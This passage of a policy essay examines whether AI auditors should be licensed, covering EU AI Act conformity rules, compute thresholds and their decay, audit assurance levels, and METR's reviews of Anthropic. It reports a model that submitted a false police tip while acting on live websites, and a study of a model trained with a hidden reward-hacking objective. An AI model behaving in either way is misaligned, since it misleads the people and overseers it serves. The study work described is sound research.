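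The Act's outside procedure also covers the product. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies therefore prefers a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which is for organizations that certify products, processes and services. An auditor accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 may be good at judging whether a company has assigned responsibility for face recognition errors, but a notified body also has to judge whether the company's evidence on the error rate is convincing. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act, since the EU has its own harmonized standard for quality management.

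### General-purpose models need no notified body

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If a developer trains one with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in Anthropic's proposal, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must inform the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

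A developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but doesn't have to hire a notified body. The Act can therefore require an approved outside assessor for a stadium's face recognition system but not for the most powerful model in the world.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, partly fills the gap. Developers that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in evaluating models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential business information they see.

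No authority examines or lists these evaluators, so the developer decides who is qualified. It can skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one it has already assessed. It can also skip them if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption prevents a shortage of evaluators from stopping a release, but it also gives a developer that dislikes outside testing a reason not to search hard.

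Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand access to these models and to evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. That could be enough for spot checks, but probably not for a full evaluation of every major release.

### Self-assessment and the exempt house

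The hiring tool is roughly comparable to a two-story house in California, where a prescriptive code and a plan check take the place of a licensed designer.

Harmonized standards are the AI Act's nearest equivalent to the building code. For biometric systems, they also work like California's framing rules, because a provider that follows them in full may assess its own system, while one that departs from them needs an approved outside assessor. This is the Act's closest match to the architects' exemption.

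But the match does not extend to hiring tools, whose providers assess themselves even when no standard exists. The standard published so far covers how a company organizes its work, so meeting it can't show whether a particular tool unfairly rejects older applicants.

The Act has no equivalent of the plan check for these tools. The authorities learn from registration that a tool exists, but nobody has to approve it. Officials can later demand the documentation, order the provider to fix or withdraw the tool, and impose fines of up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide revenue if that is higher. These penalties give providers a reason to be careful, but only if someone notices the fault. A rejected applicant usually can't see how the software treated everyone else, so bias in a tool may go unnoticed for longer than a leaking wall would.

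The fault would also affect many people at once, as New Zealand's cladding did. If employers screened 5 million applications a year with one tool that wrongly rejected 1% of them, it would wrongly reject 50,000 a year.

According to the Act's preamble, self-assessment suits an initial phase because professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the other risks of AI. This is a fair argument while so few notified bodies exist, since an outside assessor who doesn't understand hiring software might add cost and false confidence.

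The Commission can end that phase without a new law. Article 43(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, allows it to require assessment by notified bodies for any of the other listed uses. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But demand for outside assessors of hiring tools will be weak while providers check their own, so the shortage of assessors that justifies self-assessment may persist and delay the change.

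## Whether AI capability can mark the line as building size does

A model's capabilities largely determine how dangerous it is, but AI laws have so far relied on measures that are easier to establish. A line limiting which models an auditor may review would need some of the ease of counting a building's stories, and the measures closest to capability are the hardest to establish.

### Five tests of a scope line

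A scope line has to work before anyone with a license is involved, because it determines whether the job needs one. A good line would meet five conditions:

- People know which side of the line a project is on before they start work.
- The project stays on that side, and the limit keeps its meaning over time.
- A non-specialist can read the measure.
- Nobody can easily avoid the line by rearranging the work.
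- Projects above the line usually do more harm when they go wrong than projects below it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, lists three similar considerations: when people can first determine a quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Verification matters because a company that decides for itself whether a law applies may conclude that it doesn't, and the experts cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning.

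The table applies the five tests to building size and to five measures for AI.

| Measure | Known before work starts? | Stays fixed? | Can a non-specialist read it? | Hard to evade? | Tracks harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories or floor area | Yes, from the drawings | Yes, until someone extends the building | Yes, by counting or measuring | Mostly, if related buildings count together | Partly: better for fire and collapse than for leaks |
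| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | No: later training adds to it, and the same compute achieves more each year | Yes, if the developer's figure is right | No: developers can copy a larger model's skills or split up the training | Loosely, and less as methods improve |
| Developer revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | No: it changes every year | Yes | Partly: a company can live on investors' money | Barely: it measures ability to pay |
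| Benchmark scores | No: the model must exist first | No: tools and extra computing time can raise them | The score, yes; its meaning, no | No: developers can train for the test or test carelessly | Partly: they cover general skill better than specific dangers |
| Tested dangerous capabilities | No: the tests come after training | No: tools and further training can change the result | No: it takes specialists | Partly: a weak test can miss a real capability | Best, for the dangers tested |
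| Intended use | Yes, as the developer describes it | No: users find new uses | Usually | No: the developer writes the description | Well for single-purpose tools, poorly for general-purpose models |

Building size works well as a licensing threshold in every respect except predicting harm. England's height limit has been criticized on this point, and New Zealand's leaking houses were mostly small. For AI, the measures available before training predict harm poorly, and the best predictor is available only after the model exists.

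Lawmakers have good reasons to base the line on compute. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they start, and the companies that run computing facilities may be able to verify it. Verification is mostly theoretical for now, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no existing regime with an independent technical way to check whether a developer has reported its compute accurately or disclosed every relevant training run.

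Training compute also leaves out a growing part of what makes models capable. Brundage and colleagues describe how early rules focused on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning has since become more important, and so has the compute a model uses while working on an answer. Illinois counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime bases a duty on the compute used to run a model, whether by developers or users.

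Company size can be a poor guide to influence in AI. The California experts cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small organization can build a hugely influential model, and say that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as fairly small by headcount. They add that a general limit on company size could cover a large firm in another industry that is only trying out AI.

Benchmark scores measure capability more directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A legislature could in principle require a licensed auditor for any model above 2.5. But a developer can't know a model's score before training it, and the score depends on the instructions, tools and computing time the tester provides.

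A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. A limit on general skill could similarly miss a model that is mediocre overall but dangerous in biology.

The California experts recommend choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to spare small companies paperwork, a limit on revenue or headcount makes sense. Licensing auditors would be meant to ensure that they can recognize the dangers in a model. That purpose suggests using tests of dangerous capabilities, though these are also the hardest measure to use in deciding what the rule covers.

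### The tier may depend on the audit

A building official can count stories without judging whether the structure is sound, and so can determine who may design a building before anyone has to use expertise. If a tier is based on dangerous capabilities, someone has to test whether a model can, say, help a novice make a pathogen to find out whether it needs a licensed auditor, and that testing is the work the license is supposed to cover.

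Suppose a developer believes its model is harmless, places it in the lower tier and hires an unlicensed auditor who knows little biology. The auditor asks some simple questions, gets useless answers and reports no danger. The report seems to confirm that placement, so nobody looks again. If the developer had instead put a harmless model in the upper tier, a licensed auditor would have examined it and could have recommended moving it down. A model placed too low is therefore more likely to stay misplaced than one placed too high.

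California's exemption for houses has a mild version of the same problem, since an unlicensed designer may not realize that a beam is too long for the standard framing rules. But a building official checks the plans. The exemption depends on having one competent reviewer whom the designer doesn't have to find or choose, and AI has no such official yet.

Lawmakers could avoid this circularity by setting a provisional tier with easily obtained measures and raising it if evidence of danger appeared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that a compute threshold works best, if at all, as a first filter for developers that may need closer attention. *Beyond Training* similarly calls it a useful "pre-screen".

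Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar scheme in a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if its test results fell short of high safety standards.

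The EU has part of such a system for general-purpose models. When the Commission considers a model below the compute threshold, it can look at benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of business users, among other things. A scientific panel can also alert it to a risky model that the numerical limits don't cover. This changes what the developer has to do, but it doesn't affect who may audit the model.

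An invented example shows how much a provisional tier could help. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. If unlicensed auditors examined all 100, they would recognize half of the dangerous ones and miss five. Licensed auditors would recognize nine in ten and miss only one, but they would have to do 100 audits.

Suppose a cheap filter sends 28 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, to licensed auditors, who would recognize about seven of those eight. Unlicensed auditors would flag one of the two dangerous models left in the lower tier and send it to a licensed auditor. About two dangerous models would go undetected, with less than a third of the licensed work.

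The benefit depends heavily on how accurate the filter is. If it caught only three of the 10 dangerous models, about four would escape, which is little better than having no licensed auditors. The example also assumes that someone examines the models in the lower tier. Illinois requires no audit of them, so the filter's mistakes there could go unnoticed until something went wrong.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt harmless systems that a crude limit covers by mistake. These exemptions would make a low limit less burdensome for developers, but regulators would also need the power to cover dangerous systems that fall below it.

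### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Even a good filter based on compute gets worse with time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training. Let *g* be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If a model took C operations to train, a developer could match it after *t* years with C/gᵗ operations. That is less than a legal limit L once gᵗ is greater than C/L, which happens after

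t = ln(C/L) / ln(g) years.

For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations and a limit of 10²⁶, C/L is 10. If *g* is 3, then after about 2.1 years (2.30/1.10), a developer could build an equally capable model and stay below the limit.

A *g* of 3 is close to an older estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which implies a *g* of 2.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

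Some newer estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues measured how much extra compute raised capability within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models over time to better methods. On their scale, ten times more compute added about 0.39 points, and a year of better methods added about 0.30. About 16 months of better methods therefore raised capability as much as a tenfold increase in compute, which gives a *g* of about 6. The estimate ranged from 4 to 20 depending on which Llama family they used.

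The most useful current figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of the evidence by Anson Ho. His best guess, covering all stages of training, is that *g* is around 10, with an 80% chance of being between 2 and 50. He considers the evidence poor and warns that his guess might change from one day to the next.

The highest estimate in the range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability. This closely matches the regulator's problem, since one capable model below the compute limit is enough to cause harm. However, the headline figure is an average that weights each capability level subjectively.

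| Estimate | *g* | Time until a 10²⁷ model has an equal below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older estimate | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 (range 2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months |

By Epoch AI's best guess, a limit of 10²⁶ would stop covering the capabilities of a 10²⁷ model after a year. The EU's limit of 10²⁵ would cover them for two years, because each tenfold reduction in the limit adds a year. A legislature can easily take longer than that to pass a law.

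A developer that wanted to stay below the limit might do so sooner through distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The same reduction would take a model from 10²⁷ operations to 3 × 10²⁵. The most capable models may be harder to distill, but Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data, so their estimate may understate how much a developer trying to avoid the limit could reduce training compute.

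The formula treats *g* as a constant, but it probably varies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In one comparison, as Epoch AI describes it, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the Illinois limit, so applying the results to frontier models is highly speculative.

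*g* could also rise if AI speeds up AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether progress could keep accelerating without more computing hardware or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and in those cases a fixed limit would go out of date faster than the table suggests. The biggest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

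Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed limit covers more models over time even as it misses more of the dangerous ones. Officials should raise the limit if it is meant to single out the few most advanced developers, but lower it if it is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger. If *g* is 10, they would have to lower it by a factor of ten each year. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its limit but not lower it, which suits only the first purpose.

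### Newsom's objection and OpenAI's proposal

The argument over size predates the audit laws. California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of large AI models, defined partly by training cost. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law about the largest ones could give the public false confidence. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

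His point about small models has held up well, since the formula implies that a smaller model will soon match today's large one. Specialized models can be a problem even without such progress. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites a drug-discovery model that took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules above a chosen level of toxicity, including known chemical weapons.

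A proposed molecule is still a long way from a weapon, and Guha and colleagues argue that controls on laboratories and suppliers may sometimes do more good than controls on models. But the case suggests that a line for auditors should have separate triggers for particular dangers, as Brundage and colleagues also suggest for systems with weak general skills.

Newsom's point about basic functions is less convincing for general-purpose models. One customer may use a model only to summarize emails, but another can use the same model to look for security flaws. An auditor has to consider everything the model can do, even if most customers use it only for basic tasks.

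California still used a compute threshold in its 2025 frontier AI law. OpenAI's 2026 proposal, which Lehane set out, would base duties on capability instead, but only for the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. A rule limited to those laboratories would in practice depend on resources. Resources and capability identify the same developers only while dangerous capabilities stay expensive, and Lehane expects those capabilities to spread beyond a few laboratories. His post asks governments to develop common ways of measuring progress but does not specify how to measure capability.

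### Models change after release

A finished house keeps its number of stories unless someone builds another, which usually takes a permit. An AI system can become more capable without any visible change, since its developer may train it further, give it a new tool or let many copies work together. Brundage and colleagues warn that part of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The tier depends on the same facts, so it would go out of date at the same time.

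One proposal is for audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and a tier could lapse in the same way. However, it is hard to notice when a model has changed. An early tool, stampr-AI, checks whether the "fingerprint" of a model accessed over the internet has changed. A regulator could use it to detect a new version, but not to determine whether that version is more dangerous.

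Capability is harder to use as a basis for tiers when a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters. The developer can't see what later users add, and no official can recall every copy. An auditor could partly allow for this by testing the model in its most dangerous plausible form. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss model, outside experts reviewed the company's risk assessment, including work on versions that OpenAI had deliberately fine-tuned to be more dangerous. For open models, such versions seem a better basis for the tier than the released one.

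The lag between closed and open models also limits how long an upper tier can contain a capability. Lehane expects open models from around the world to come increasingly close to today's frontier. If they trailed by six months, for example, anyone could download and change an open model with similar abilities half a year after a licensed auditor examined the closed one. The audit would still protect the closed model's customers, but it would do little to prevent misuse by people who could switch to the open model.

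Tools matter for small models too. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model indicated on the site's form that it might have information. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators.

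Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) places the model in the company's "small, fast model class". A line based on size would probably have put it below Anthropic's larger models, but the false tip was possible because the model could submit forms on live websites. The incident gives some reason to consider a system's tools and access when setting its tier, but the harm was slight, so it is a poor argument for requiring a licensed auditor for every small model with a web browser.

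### Many agents and many users

California's clustering rule stops designers from splitting a project into small buildings on one lot, but AI developers and users can also split up their work. Brundage and colleagues note that people have broken harmful projects into innocent-looking pieces and spread them across several accounts, first in academic research and later in real misuse. An auditor who looked at only one account or agent might find nothing wrong.

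Deciding what to add up is harder. Tadepalli argues that, in research, no number of first-year computer science students would equal one leading researcher in the field. A thousand copies of a weak model can do a thousand times as much of what one copy can do, but if Tadepalli is right, they can't necessarily do what one strong model can. A group of agents that can each find simple security flaws could attack far more websites than one agent could, but it might be no closer to designing a pathogen.

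A clustering rule for AI should therefore depend on the danger. For spam, fraud and simple cyberattacks, officials could reasonably add up the agents that one person or company controls. For biological weapons, they would do better to test the whole group on a difficult task, because its abilities might be no greater than one agent's, or much greater if the agents divide the work well. Adding up training compute would not account for the extra agents in either case, since copying a model requires no new training.

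Wide use also increases the harm a fault can do, as it did with New Zealand's cladding. If a million people each ask a small model ten questions a day, and one answer in 100,000 is dangerously wrong, the model gives 100 dangerous answers a day. Wide use makes a competent audit more valuable too, because one auditor who finds the fault can protect all the users.

The number of users is a fairly simple measure, and EU law already uses it for very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a developer learns the number only after release, and the developer of an open model may never learn it. The number therefore can't determine a model's first tier, though it could be a good reason to raise the tier later.

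### A scope rule with an override

A scope rule for AI auditors could combine cheap measures with the two devices that California uses for houses, the official's override and the clustering rule. The following is a sketch, not an existing proposal:

- Before training, a model goes into the upper tier if its planned compute or training cost is above a limit, or if its developer is building it for a listed dangerous field such as the design of toxic molecules. Passing one limit is enough.
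- A model that someone distills or fine-tunes from an upper-tier model also starts in the upper tier.
- Systems under common control count together if they use the same model or work on the same task.
- Lower-tier systems undergo a short set of standard tests, which anyone may run, and their developers report serious incidents.
- A public official with technical staff can raise any system's tier, giving reasons such as a test result, an incident, a new tool or a sudden increase in users. The official can lower it only after a licensed auditor has examined the system.
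- Each year, officials review the compute limit and may move it in either direction.

Only licensed auditors could assess systems in the upper tier. The table shows how the rule would treat some imaginary systems if the compute limit were 10²⁶.

| System | Starting tier | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model trained with 10²⁷ operations | Upper | A licensed audit that finds little danger |
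| Model distilled from it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Upper, because of its source | A licensed audit that finds little danger |
| Another developer's small model, with access to live websites | Lower | An incident like the false police tip |
| Small model built to design toxic molecules | Upper, because of its purpose | A licensed audit that finds little danger |
| Downloaded lower-tier model that an anonymous user has made more dangerous | Lower | The override, if officials ever find it |

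This would catch several systems that a compute limit alone would miss. It would also err on the side of caution, since a model wrongly placed in the upper tier could be moved out of it.

But it would not remove the circularity. The official would still have to recognize danger from a few test results and incident reports, many of them from the developer, without the detailed code that a building official can consult. The standard tests for the lower tier would also need broad agreement, which doesn't exist yet. The California experts consider it an open question which risk evaluations people can trust. If the tests were too easy, a clean result would mean little.

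A further weakness is that much of the evidence for raising a model's tier would appear only after people had started using it, whereas a building official can require an engineer before anyone pours the foundations. The developer of a closed model could still restrict access while a licensed auditor took over. With an open model, the override would change who had to audit the next version but would not affect copies already in circulation.

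The rule would also rely on facts that developers can hide. A company could understate its compute or distill a competitor's model without admitting it. Establishing that one party controls a group of agents is much harder than establishing the boundaries of a lot, especially if that party spreads the agents across accounts and countries.

Lowering the compute limit to keep up with better methods would cause other problems. If officials cut it tenfold every year, it would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³ in three years and cover many developers whose models were harmless. If they cut it more slowly and *g* turned out to be 50, dangerous models would fall below it within months. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible end point, where a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Controls based on compute would then probably become unworkable, and officials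 could no longer expect to know which models needed an auditor.

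## Whether a license would make AI audits better

Even if officials knew which models needed a licensed auditor, the license would help only if its holders did better audits than people without one. That depends on two assumptions, each only partly true: that an exam or a record of past work can identify good auditors, and that lack of skill is one of the main problems with audits today.

### What an exam could test

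An architects' exam can test how to support a roof because engineers agree on the answer, but AI auditors agree on much less. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intended. But outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence before anyone talks much about "auditing".

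An exam on loss of control could therefore test whether candidates know the current methods, but nobody could be sure the methods work. Similarly, New Zealand's architects had learned little in their formal training about keeping water out of buildings.

Other parts of the job are easier to examine. If a model writes code to break into a computer, an examiner can run the code and see whether it works. An examiner can also give candidates company records with a safety test missing and see who notices.

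For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, a broad term for checking AI systems and communicating how far people can trust them. The interviewees agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how to apply it. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying people in separate "tracks". That would suit a field where some risks are much better understood than others, because a board could open a cybersecurity track now and add one for loss of control when the science improves.

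A practical exam might work even where the theory is weak. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training. They then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate the model. Three teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included searching the training data and studying the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only question the model and read its replies, did not find it.

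A licensing board could set candidates a similar puzzle and mark them against the known answer, but a flaw that examiners plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The result also suggests that lack of access hindered the fourth team more than lack of skill, though four teams are too few to be sure.

### Grading the audit instead of the auditor

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose grade each audit by how much confidence it can support.

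| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What can stay hidden | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Capabilities that are hard to bring out; anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
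| 3: high | Several years; full access to every model, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

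In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1, the lowest, was achievable, and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors standardized their methods and found ways to protect trade secrets. They thought heavy investment might make level 3 possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that fails certain safety tests. At level 1, the auditor reads the policy and asks staff whether they followed it. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the tests, reads the record of the release decision and checks that the released model is the one the company tested. At level 3, the auditor can watch the company make the decision. At level 4, the auditor assumes the records may be false and looks for secret copies of the model.

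The same person could do either of the first two audits. A licensed auditor with level 1 access might well learn less than an unlicensed one with level 2 access. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor can assess a system correctly and still be wrong about the company. For example, a company might control its main product well but have a poorly controlled internal model with wider permissions that nobody showed the auditor.

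The levels include some requirements for the auditor. A small team with ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures can do a level 1 audit. Level 2 requires accredited organizations that do not depend too heavily on one client and that observe a waiting period when staff move between auditing and industry. From level 3 upward, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body must receive the unredacted report.

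This suggests another possible way to decide which audits require a license, though Brundage and colleagues do not propose it. A legislature could let anyone perform level 1 audits and reserve deeper ones for license holders. An audit's depth, unlike a model's capability, is set in the contract before work starts. But this rule would not ensure that licensed auditors examine the most dangerous models unless another rule required deeper audits of those models.

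### Britain starts with certification

Britain is trying to build an AI auditing profession before deciding whether to restrict who can enter it. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* reports that the government considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It gave priority to certifying or registering individuals. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* points out that accrediting firms is harder because it depends on technical standards, which are still few and narrow.

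Under the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, a consortium is to start by developing a voluntary code of ethics, a skills and competencies framework, and a map of the information that auditors need to see. It can then work toward a certification or registration scheme. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) dates the launch to June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on professional standards, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

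A certificate for individuals is therefore still some way off, because the consortium first has to define the competence that it would confirm. (Separately, the national accreditation body, UKAS, is working on accreditation for organizations that certify companies' AI management systems.)

Britain has good reason not to start with a license. The AI assurance industry employed around 12,500 people in 2024, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*, and most of them presumably check ordinary business systems rather than frontier models. Requiring an exam could put many of them out of work before anyone knew what the exam should contain. A voluntary certificate would let them keep working, including those who do careless work.

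Groves and colleagues found support for certification among their interviewees, but also disagreement about who should award it and doubts that it would make practice consistent. The interviewees expected regulation and market demand to do more than certification to professionalize the field. techUK reports that investors already ask for assurance evidence and that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. If they insisted on certified auditors, certification could become compulsory in practice for much of the market without a new law.

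### Prices, supply and quality in other occupations

Economists have studied licensing mostly in occupations very different from AI auditing, and have found clearer effects on prices and the number of workers than on quality. The White House's *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* (2015) reviewed this research and found that stricter licensing came with higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but with better quality in only two of 12.

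*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, 2023) compares the same occupations across states with different shares of licensed workers. It estimates that licensing all of an occupation's workers, rather than none, raises wages by about 15% and cuts employment by about 29%.

The measure of quality is indirect. If customers think licensed work is better, they will pay more for it, and employment will fall less than the higher price alone would suggest. Customers' greater willingness to pay offset about 80% of the price increase, so they seem to have gained some quality, but not enough to justify the higher price. Counting the extra training, licensing reduced the value that the occupation created for workers and customers by about 12%.

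Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues (2020) measured customers' reactions more directly in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, using data from a website where people hire professionals for home repairs and improvements. The site displayed a professional's license only after verifying it, so the researchers could compare customers' choices before and after the license appeared. Customers cared more about prices and reviews than about licenses. In states and trades with stricter licensing, fewer professionals competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the site again.

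These results are weak evidence about hidden dangers. A homeowner can judge whether an electrician was punctual and tidy, but may give a five-star rating without knowing that the wiring will start a fire in ten years.

Architects are harder to study in this way. Every US state licenses them, so researchers can't compare states that do with states that don't. In *Economic Impact of Regulation in the Field of Liberal Professions in Different Member States*, Paterson, Fink and Ogus (2003) compared European countries' rules for architects and several other professions. They found no sign that markets worked badly where the rules were lighter, but they did not study how often buildings failed.

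The study most relevant to safety is about midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared US states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Doctors already knew a good deal about preventing infection by then, so a license could require midwives to know something useful. A license for testing AI models' cyberattack skills might have a similar benefit, but it is harder to see how one for judging loss of control could do so yet.

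Higher prices would matter little for frontier AI audits. If a license raised the price of a $1 million audit by 15%, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay an extra $150,000, or 0.03% of that revenue. Having fewer auditors would be worse. If ten organizations could audit frontier models and three failed to get a license, developers might have to wait months for an audit or accept a shallower one.

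Kleiner and Soltas's estimate of the overall loss from licensing covers only workers and their customers. An AI audit would mainly benefit people who neither perform it nor buy it, so licensing auditors could be worthwhile even if every auditor and developer lost money.

If licensing auditors made AI catastrophes less likely, the benefit would be almost impossible to observe in the record of disasters. Suppose companies with unlicensed auditors have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and licensing halves it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need records covering about 4,700 company-years under each system, which would take 470 years with ten companies in each group.

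A licensing board would have to judge auditors by things that happen more often. It could plant flaws in test models and count how many each auditor finds, or have a second auditor repeat part of the work. Without these checks, the board might not learn for decades whether its license improved audits.

### One evaluator with two levels of access

METR reviewed parts of the same Anthropic risk report twice in the fall of 2026, with very different access each time. The reviews covered different subjects, so they are not a clean experiment, but they help separate an auditor's competence from what the auditor may see and publish.

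Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, only on the company's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or remove any part of it. The company removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

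The November work went much deeper. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR's list of the data, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes training metrics, the computing power used in each area and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase.

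This access led METR to question part of Anthropic's own assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not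 discuss.

A license would not have given METR's readers any of the missing evidence. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different expert might have read it differently.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for outside evaluators as a substitute for publishing such information. The evaluators would see the evidence and share "reasoned conclusions" with everyone else.

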